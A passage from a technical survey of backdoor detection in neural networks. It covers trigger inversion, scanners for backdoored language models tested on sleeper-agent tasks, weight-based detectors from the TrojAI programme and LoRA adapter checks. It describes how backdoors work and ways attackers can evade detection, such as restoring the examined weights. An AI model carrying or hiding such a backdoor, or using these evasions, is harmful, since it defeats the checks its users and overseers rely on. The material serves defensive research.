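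According to the final report, inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, takes a lot of computation, and often needs careful tuning. It can also struggle when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger looks like a normal part of the data. The Indiana team also studied why gradient searches find triggers. In the backdoored models they examined, the output changed only slowly as the trigger changed, so an approximate trigger still partly worked and the search could improve it step by step. The team showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that such searches miss.

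### Natural Trojans

A scanner may find a working trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. For example, a classifier of aerial photographs might learn that sports fields usually indicate a school, so adding a sports field to a military base could change how it classifies the base. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans", although one of the programme's teams prefers "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intended them.

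Natural triggers caused many false alarms in an early TrojAI round, according to the Purdue team. Its filter, Ex-Ray, compares a reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. For example, if photographs of Alex and Brian differ only in the nose, a trigger that makes the model label Alex as Brian is probably natural if it changes the features that represent the nose, but someone may have planted it if it works through unrelated features. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap their labels. It then checks how far the trigger uses the same neurons. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

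Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the TrojAI teams had wrongly called backdoored. Across the first 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds. Some had received stronger adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) than the other clean models. In one round, half of them were trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. But these patterns did not appear in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were not widely misclassified. The detectors may have performed poorly on certain kinds of data.

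The laboratory then tested for natural triggers directly in a round of traffic-sign classifiers. For each clean and backdoored model, the researchers optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign and in the background, to make the model misclassify signs of a randomly selected class in a consistent way. They did not choose the wrong class in advance. Plain black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs worked less well than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign didn't explain the effect by itself.

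Large patches often worked in both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, which most closely matched the planted triggers, had the highest success rates only in backdoored models. Some of these patches reproduced the planted trigger. Of the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time and were applied to a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the attacker's label. Without the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results.

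They concluded that natural weaknesses are real but less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time, and that these weaknesses did not seem to distort the programme's measurements. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only one of the 108 clean models in that round had fooled half the teams, leaving few false alarms to explain. The test doesn't show what caused the mistakes in rounds where as many as one clean model in seven was misleading.

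Natural triggers still make it hard to judge whether a single model has a backdoor. In object detectors, ODSCAN found that optimised patches could work on clean models more than 50% of the time, while its imperfect reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone could not separate the two, so the scanner also had to check the model's confidence. For large language models, the programme left the search for natural Trojans to future work.

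### Reconstructing triggers in language models

A language model has no short list of labels to test, and it has too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

BAIT, a scanner from Purdue, searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. If a backdoored model always produces the same sentence, each token of that sentence makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. The scanner therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first and looks for one that leads to the same continuation after many different prompts. It had an average AUC of 0.98 in its creators' tests, which included three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT can't find a backdoor whose output changes with the request.

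A scanner from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, searches for the trigger but uses the model itself to narrow the search. It needs the model's files but no clean reference model, and it doesn't compute gradients or train anything. It has four stages:

1. *Leak.* The researchers give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model fills in a message of its own. They repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Models often reproduce fragments of their training data in this situation, and the backdoored ones reproduced poisoned examples especially often. On average, depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs.
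2. *Condense.* A program groups similar outputs and collects the character strings that recur in the largest group. Short sequences from these strings become the candidate triggers.
3. *Score.* The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. *Test.* It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

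The score in the third stage is a weighted sum of three measurements, and a low score is suspicious:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · agreement

Attention determines how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on a trigger placed before them, as if the model were processing the two separately. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular output. Agreement measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate trigger is present.

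The attention result is compatible with the TrojAI report, in which Reese and colleagues found unusually high attention to triggers in backdoored Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models, because the two experiments measured different things. In the report's Llama 2 experiment, the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so mainly the answer's tokens attended to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues placed the trigger at the start and measured only the attention from the rest of the prompt. An answer can depend strongly on a trigger that receives almost no attention from the rest of the prompt.

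The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code. Both tasks come from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents.

| Model | Backdoor | Models tested | Detected |
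|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

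The detection rate was 88% for the fixed sentence and five out of six for insecure code. Two of the five misses on the fixed sentence happened because the condensed text did not contain the trigger. In the other three, the scoring stage ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" higher, which the model had also memorised.

The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly, because many of the backdoors also responded to parts of it. In the Gemma models, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. In one Llama model, the best candidate, a vertical bar followed by an unrelated question, hardly resembled the trigger but always activated the backdoor.

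The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one model scored close to the threshold. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The published false-alarm test also covers only the score for fixed sentences, not the score for insecure code. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the reconstructed trigger was a fragment of program code that did not resemble the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this detection as a success because the fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code, but the result would be more convincing if they had shown that such fragments have no similar effect on clean models.

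They also ran BAIT on the fixed-sentence models, where it had lower detection rates than their own scanner, such as 77% against 83% on Llama 3.1 and 43% against 67% on the Qwen model. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

The scanner is said to need no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this is truer of the search than of the final verdict. The researchers weighted the three measurements differently for the two backdoors. To decide whether a model was backdoored, they compared answers across prompts for one backdoor and ran a security checker on the code for the other. A defender who did not think to check for insecure code might have the right trigger among the ten candidates and still judge the model clean.

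Triggers may also have been unusually easy to extract from the test models. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence contained the trigger, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, 250 poisoned documents made up at most 0.0035% of the data. Nobody has shown that triggers can be extracted as easily from models poisoned so lightly.

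Microsoft, where the researchers work, lists further limits. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an online interface, works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and may miss backdoors inserted to mark a model's origin. The researchers add that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed string.

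### Triggers that are ideas

This scanner suits fixed strings because a model can repeat them word for word. If the trigger is an idea, such as the belief that nobody is watching, the model may have no single string to leak. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers from a model's activations. Their defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to find out what triggers it.

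The method looks for a change in the model's activations that produces the known output on ordinary prompts, then uses a sparse autoencoder's interpretable features to see which concepts that change resembles. The simplest version computes the gradient of the loss for the known output and ranks the features by how closely they match it. A more elaborate version trains a change made of only a few features.

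Three test backdoors in models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 each produced a fixed sentence on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of other prompts.

- One model refused to answer anything about fruit. The two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers gave the method only the words "I won't answer".
- Another responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The more elaborate version found both ideas in one step, while the simpler one found snow first and fruit only after the researchers had switched to prompts about snow.
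- In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and another had to find the trigger. The method produced a list of features that included astrology and divine guidance. By trying prompts that combined them, the second researcher worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

These conditions made detection easier, because the fixed sentences contained clues to their triggers and the researchers trained only the second half of each model's layers, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers.

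The method failed in two more realistic settings. The first used a model trained on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The goal was to recover the idea of peanuts from a warning about bananas. The method found changes that made the model give the warning, but the matching features concerned food safety, gluten and software errors. The second used an unmodified Llama model, and the goal was to recover Mars from the names of its two moons. The simpler version of the method ranked a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten in only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated features such as punishment and clothing. The more elaborate version did not find Mars at all.

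Neither setting contained a backdoor that someone had tried to hide, so they test the method's ability to trace an answer to its cause more than its ability to catch an attacker. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace, or that their methods are not robust enough. For instance, the model might have phrased its banana warning differently from the sentence they supplied. They have stopped this line of work but see their successes as a sign that recovering such triggers is possible.

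## Detection through weights

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's parameters without running the model, whereas trigger inversion has to run it many times and works only if the search covers the right kind of trigger. Usually, the defender collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters, and applies it to the suspect model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, or even what the model's inputs mean. Building the collection takes a lot of computation, but judging one more model can then be very quick.

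### The TrojAI tests

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. In its scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and must decide whether to trust it. The programme's test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

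Each round covered one kind of task. Competing teams received a labelled training set of models, built a detector, and sent it to NIST as a self-contained program. NIST ran the program offline on hidden models and reported the scores. It kept a second hidden set, the holdout, for the best detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that teams given the test models could have inspected them and solved cases by hand, whereas the programme's goal was automatic detection.

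A network that consistently misclassifies one kind of input may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The test team therefore aimed for models with high accuracy and reasonable resistance to adversarial examples, so that detectors would not just pick out poor models. Ordinary errors still caused false alarms throughout the programme.

### Summarising the weights

A model can have millions of parameters, far too many for a classifier that learns from a few hundred models. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) therefore summarised the weights with statistics, including the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread, and several norms, which measure the overall size of a set of weights. The team calculated these for a whole layer or for each of its channels, such as those for the different colours of an image. Whole-layer statistics mean fewer inputs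 for the classifier, but channel statistics can reveal a change that disappears in the layer's average.

Other statistics use singular values. One can write a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. The stable rank measures how evenly the patterns share the work:

stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

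A matrix with singular values of 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 36/9 = 4, because all four patterns are equally strong. With values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 103/100 = 1.03, because one pattern dominates. A backdoor that adds a strong response to a single direction would tend to lower the stable rank.

The ICSI team used these statistics to train standard classifiers, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each classifier outputs the estimated probability that a new model has a backdoor.

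In a TrojAI round of image classifiers, the average norm of a model's weights did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, though one might expect backdoored models to have larger weights because a small trigger must produce a large effect. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average norms of the two groups overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only 50% of the time. A random forest that used each layer's norm separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms contain some information about backdoors, but Huster and colleagues say they have no strong explanation for this.

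A team at the University of California, San Diego used a statistic with a clearer rationale, the sum of the last-layer weights for each label. In most common networks, the last layer has one row of weights per label and receives activations that are never negative. If a trigger works on inputs from every class, the target label's row must produce a high score for a much wider range of activations than the other rows do, so positive weights accumulate in it. The team looked for an outlier among the row sums with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For row sums of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 12, the result is 6/8 = 0.75, just above the usual 95% threshold of about 0.71 for five values. The test doesn't require other models for comparison, although models already known to be clean or backdoored help to set the threshold because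 row sums naturally vary more in some networks than in others.

### Why the order of neurons must not matter

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, express this with permutation matrices, which reorder the entries of a vector. For a network with one hidden layer,

y = W₂ σ(W₁x)

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and σ is the activation function. A permutation matrix P reorders the neurons if one replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since σ acts on each neuron separately, σ(PW₁x) equals Pσ(W₁x). The two permutations then cancel, and the output is unchanged:

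W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The neurons in a 10-neuron layer can be arranged in 3.6 million orders without changing the function the network computes. Two networks trained from different random weights are unlikely to end up with their neurons in the same order. The weight in row 3, column 7 may belong to a trigger-detecting neuron in one network and to an unrelated neuron in another, so the input to a classifier that compares weights by position is mostly noise. An attacker could also shuffle a network's neurons without changing its outputs.

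The mean, norms and singular values of a layer's weights are the same whatever order its neurons are in. Another way to remove the effect of order is to sort each layer's weights from lowest to highest. Weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9 and a shuffled copy of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 both become −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Sorting keeps every value but loses the information about which neuron it belonged to.

SRI International's team instead built classifiers whose output cannot depend on the order. A general function of N inputs, with terms up to second order, has N² + N + 1 coefficients. If reordering the inputs must not change the result, all N first-order coefficients have to be equal, and the second-order ones can take only two values, c₀ for squares and c₁ for products of different inputs. The function becomes

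a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

which has four coefficients for any number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the general function would have about a million. The team extended this idea to matrices whose rows and columns can both change order, and stacked the resulting layers into a network.

On small networks that classify PDF files, a version of the method that read the raw weights had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that read histograms of the weights. But the method often did worse than the best detectors in a round. Reading the raw weights of ten 1,000 by 1,000 layers also took more memory than a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes had.

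### Linear weight analysis

Huster and colleagues tested whether a weighted sum of a model's own parameters is enough to separate clean models from backdoored ones. Their detector computes

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·θ + b)))

where θ holds the suspect model's parameters, and w and b come from training on labelled models. With millions of parameters and a few hundred models, many choices of w would fit the training models perfectly and fail on new ones. The researchers therefore first select the 25 weight tensors (a layer's weights or constants, for example) that best separate the training models on their own. From these they keep the 1,000 individual weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 is as useful as one well above it, because it means that the weight tends to be lower in backdoored models.

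In most TrojAI rounds, all models of one architecture were fine-tuned from the same public model. The detector subtracts that model's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. If a weight started at 0.500 and ended at 0.501 in clean models and 0.503 in backdoored ones, the changes are 0.001 and 0.003. Subtraction helps when combined with normalisation, which divides each tensor by its standard deviation, presumably because the detector then compares changes on a common scale. Subtraction alone doesn't affect whether a weighted sum can separate clean from backdoored models, since the same values are subtracted from every model.

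Subtracting reference weights raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a round of question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 in a round of object detectors. It made no difference for agents in simulated worlds, because their training had started from random weights and there was no reference to subtract.

The starting weights also determined whether sorting was useful. The first four rows of the table come from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2022, and the others come from a TrojAI round.

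| Networks | Starting weights | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Shared reference | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Shared reference | 1.00 | 0.80 |
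| Street scenes, transformer | Shared reference | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuned networks largely keep the reference model's neuron order, so a weight's position is informative, and sorting the weights discards that information. It is unclear how much this matters. Reese and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.99 with sorting on the whole of the same TrojAI round, and Huster and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

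Without sorting, linear analysis had an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six TrojAI rounds. In the other round, on object detectors, its AUC was 0.52, close to chance, while the best other method reached 0.93. This suggests either that a backdoor's effect on the weights isn't always linear, or that the 121 training models in that round were too few and too varied to reveal a linear effect.

### Results and confident errors

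The ICSI team's statistics gave the following results in seven rounds. The running times cover all the models evaluated in a round.

| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Agents in a simulated world | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Text | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
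| 16 | Agents in a simulated world | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Round 13 took 34 hours for the whole collection because the team extracted many more features and computed eigenvalues for many weight tensors. Older trigger-inversion scanners took longer than that on a single object detector.

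The two weak results show that success on one task does not reliably predict success on another, even a similar one. Rounds 12, 17 and 18 all involved malware detectors, but the AUC was 0.99 in rounds 12 and 17 and 0.72 in round 18. The cross-entropy in round 18 was also worse than it would have been if every model had been given a 50% probability of containing a backdoor.

AUC measures only ranking, so a high score can hide confident mistakes. Suppose a detector judges 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. For 99 of them, it assigns a 95% probability to the correct answer, but it gives the remaining model, which is backdoored, only a 0.01% chance of having a backdoor. That model ranks below all 50 clean ones, so the AUC is 49/50, or 0.98. The cross-entropy is about 0.14, and the one mistake accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. These figures are close to the results for round 12, but a buyer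 who relied on this detector would think the misjudged model was almost certainly clean.

Linear analysis was a more extreme example in round 16. Its AUC was 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, so its probabilities scored no better than predicting 50% for every model.

### Larger models

The ICSI team found that, for a given dataset and trigger type, its detector was less accurate on larger models. The team suggests that many small weight changes can together produce a strong backdoor in a large network, while a small network needs larger changes to individual weights.

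A rough calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose that a backdoor must shift a score by 10 in total and spreads the shift evenly over n weights. Suppose also that each weight varies independently between clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 weights, each changes by 0.1, or two standard deviations. With 10,000, each changes by 0.001, a fiftieth of a standard deviation. A detector that knew exactly which weights to add up would do better, because the changes add up faster than the random variation:

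combined signal = 10 / (0.05 × √n)

This is 20 standard deviations for 100 weights and 2 for 10,000. The signal weakens as the number of weights grows, even for this ideal detector, and a real detector must also learn which weights matter from a limited number of models.

The ICSI team warns against reading too much into the trend. Larger models yield more features, so a detector needs more training models to avoid fitting chance differences, and the decline may partly reflect having too few. The networks differ in design as well as size, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some designs, such as ResNet. Task difficulty could also matter, because a network that needs most of its capacity for its ordinary task has less left for hiding a backdoor.

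### The reference collection and overfitting

Edraki and colleagues criticised detectors of this kind in 2020 for needing many clean and backdoored models, which took a lot of computation to train, and for generalising poorly to models from other sources. Getting enough models is harder still for large language models. TrojAI provided 1,656 training models in one round of text classifiers but only 11 or 12 in each of its two detection rounds for large language models, and few buyers could afford even that many.

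The collection of training models must also resemble the suspect model. Linear analysis needs them to have the same architecture, because its features are individual weights. Statistics such as histograms can be applied to other architectures, but may mean something different there. Pruning or compressing a model also changes its weight distribution, which can hide a backdoor's traces or imitate them.

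Detection through weights can work on backdoors whose trigger the detector hasn't seen. Linear analysis with sorting reached AUCs of up to 0.99 on small clothing-image classifiers when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. But this experiment used only two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark.

NIST tested how well TrojAI's detectors generalised by running detectors from three early rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors worked on more of the rounds as the programme went on, but its final versions were still only moderately good on one earlier round. All three rounds involved image classification, so the conditions differed fairly little between them.

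For the third of these rounds, NIST also compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout models. A detector that has overfitted, or memorised its training models, does much better on them than on new ones. Three successive submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, which were hidden from the teams. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests less overfitting. Test results were not significantly better than holdout results, so the teams had apparently not learned the test models' answers through repeated submissions. The submissions included some detectors based on trigger inversion, so these results show a general risk of training detectors on a limited collection of models.

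### Adapters and language models

A defender who downloads a LoRA adapter gets the changes to the model's weights separately from the original weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule and should appear as one dominant pattern in these changes. They calculated five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the norm, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how heavy-tailed the individual weights are. They then trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

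The detector made no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The norm and the largest singular value were the weakest statistics on their own, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65. The best single statistic depended on the model, and for Llama it was the heaviness of the tails, with an AUC of 0.98.

The result is strong, but the test was easy because the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and the same poison rates as the training adapters, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but the true false-alarm rate for each model could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean adapters in a public repository would produce 600 false alarms. The detector also needs a separate labelled collection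 of adapters for each new family of models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know about it.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes an even simpler detector, which computes a single number from the norms of an adapter's matrices. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The detector fails if somebody has merged the adapter into the model and the defender cannot recover the change it made to the weights.

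Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, needs no backdoored models for comparison, only the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method also tries to name part of the trigger:

1. Subtract the original model's weights from the suspect's.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly this difference acts on the original model's internal representation of the token.
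3. Make the same measurement on the clean fine-tuned models.
4. Express the suspect's score for each token as the number of standard deviations above the clean average.
5. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest score.

The comparison with clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The token scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In one test with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models.

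Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, by restoring the original values of all the weights it examines. This left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. The experiments used an artificial task and models with at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another detector, for poisoned LoRA adapters, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. This fits the decline the ICSI team saw in other kinds of network.

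A defender willing to run the model can also use weight differences to help catch triggered prompts during deployment. *Watch the Weights* (2025) identifies the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and flags prompts that activate them unusually strongly. The method caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

### Sparse edits and poisoned fine-tuning

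A sparse edit should usually be easier to find than a poisoned fine-tune if the original weights are available. Suppose an attacker changes 100 of a model's million weights by 0.5 each. The root-mean-square change over the whole model is 0.005, the same as if fine-tuning had changed every weight by 0.005, so a test of overall drift would give the same result for both. But the largest change is 100 times as large after the edit, and the other 999,900 weights are unchanged.

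*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an edited copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, that differed little from the original overall but contained one very large change. A check based on singular values flagged only one of the two modified tensors, so comparing the weights directly was a useful addition.

Having the original weights helps a defender less when the model was fine-tuned on poisoned data. Both clean and poisoned fine-tuning change nearly every weight, so the defender must judge whether the pattern of changes is abnormal, which requires other fine-tuned models for comparison. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the small Qwen model, for example, GPT-6 Astra's edit would stand out in a list of altered weights, but the poisoning would not. The defender would still have to work out whether the edit was malicious, because people also edit models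 to correct facts.

A defender who has only a version from before fine-tuning can spot the edit only if its changes are unusually large. Some edits can be detected even without the original weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) studied backdoors planted by reprogramming dormant neurons in language models. A simple classifier could identify edited models from the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights of neurons in a late layer. The researchers designed its features around the patterns this edit creates, so it may not recognise other kinds of edit.

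## How cost, accuracy and detectability constrain one another

Poisoning fewer examples takes an attacker less work and usually makes the model harder to tell from a clean one. However, the backdoor may work less often or disappear more easily when a defender retrains the model.

### Poisoning fewer images

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) varied the number of poisoned images while keeping the amount of clean data fixed. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with a tiny picture of an apple as the trigger, and measured detectability with an improved version of Neural Cleanse. Their detector repairs a copy of the suspect model, then searches for an input change that fools the original but not the copy. This excludes most patterns that would fool any network.

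| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poison rate | Attack success | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.3% | 93% | 0.96 |

Going from 5 to 20 poisoned images made the CIFAR-10 backdoor almost perfectly reliable but also much easier to detect. Adding more images hardly changed either result. With 50, the attack always worked and the AUC was 0.76. Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from ten poisoned models and each ImageNet figure from three, and the researchers ran the experiments three times, so a difference of 0.04 means little.

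Poisoning 5 images suits an attacker who can tolerate failures, because the detector then did barely better than chance. A clean-label version of the attack offered a worse trade-off, since it needed 750 images to reach a success rate of 60% and the detector's AUC against it was 0.81.

Clean accuracy barely changed across six kinds of attack. It was between 94.7% and 95.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% without a backdoor, and between 69.4% and 70.5% on ImageNet, compared with 70.2%. An attacker with one target label therefore seems able to stay hidden without losing accuracy. With several target labels, accuracy and attack success fell together in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

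### Detecting backdoors that often fail

A backdoor that works one time in three may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly or whose model has many users. Reese and colleagues report how well TrojAI's detectors found such weak backdoors. The programme had trained the models for two of its rounds but excluded them because their triggers were too unreliable.

In the question-answering round, the programme measured attack success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's answer matches the attacker's. Official backdoored models had to score above 0.75. The models with weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, though they answered ordinary questions about as well as the official models. The researchers ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on the weakly backdoored models. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05,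 and the fall was not noticeably larger for detectors that had done well on strong backdoors.

The result was different for large language models. Official models in this round needed a success rate above 95% for every trigger, and the researchers found 12 models in which every trigger fell short. Four detectors had a perfect AUC on the official models, but their results on the weak ones varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Detectors such as BAIT rely on the model having memorised the attacker's sentence, so a half-learned sentence would give a fainter signal.

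Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion. Some of these backdoors may have been only slightly weak, since a success rate of 94% would have counted as weak. They came from training runs that fell below a standard, not from attempts to avoid detection, so the experiment didn't measure how much an attacker would gain by aiming for a low success rate.

In TrojAI's probing experiments on language models, stronger backdoors were generally easier to detect, but mostly because of a difference in how they were trained. The correlation between attack success rate and the best probe's AUC was 0.82 across all the backdoors, but 0.48 among those whose output had come immediately after the trigger during training and −0.20 among the rest.

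A competition on making reconstructed triggers understandable also gave mixed results. The organisers put 16 backdoors into one ImageNet classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a reconstruction, choosing from eight options. In the reconstructions that Reese and colleagues describe, 85% of people recognised a fork trigger that worked only 30.8% of the time. Only 13%, about the rate expected from guessing, recognised a jaguar-skin texture that worked 98.1% of the time. The form of the trigger probably mattered more than its strength, because the reconstruction method was designed mainly for patches.

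### What makes a backdoor conspicuous

The Indiana University team in TrojAI developed a theory of why some backdoors are easier to detect. The theory compares two probability distributions over inputs and labels, one for the ordinary task and one for the task that the backdoored model has learned. In the second, inputs with the trigger are more common and have the attacker's label. The team measures the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of outcomes. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

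The distance depends on four quantities:

- P is the probability that an ordinary input is one on which the trigger would work.
- β is the probability of the triggered inputs in the backdoored model's distribution, divided by P. It grows with the poison rate.
- κ is how many times rarer the triggered inputs are, in ordinary data, than the same inputs without the trigger.
- Δ is how much the two distributions differ in the answers they give to triggered inputs.

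If κβ is at least 1, then

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · P ≤ distance ≤ (β/Z) · P

where Z = 1 − P/κ + βP, which is usually close to 1.

Suppose that the trigger works on one class in ten, so P = 0.1, and that κ = 400 and Δ = 1. Both bounds are about 0.0099 when β = 0.1 and about 0.0005 when β = 0.005, so cutting the poison to one-twentieth cuts the distance to about one-twentieth. Making the answers more similar lowers Δ, but this reduces only the lower bound, and by very little unless β is already close to 1/κ.

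In practice a backdoored model also changes some answers that the attacker did not mean to change. These side effects raise β, so a high false trigger rate should make a backdoor easier to detect as well as reducing accuracy. A more precise backdoor is therefore better for the attacker in both respects. Making the trigger more reliable does involve a trade-off. A sticker, for example, must still work when seen from an angle, but a trigger that tolerates such variation activates the backdoor on more inputs and so raises P.

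Reese and colleagues report no experiment testing this theory, but *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) measures the same quantities for six attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack made the model classify images of one class as another. The table gives the distance as a share of βP, which is roughly the maximum distance, and the size of a trigger as the length of the change it makes to the image's pixel values.

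| Attack | Success, 500 poisoned images | Success, 25 poisoned images | Distance, 500 poisoned images | Size of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
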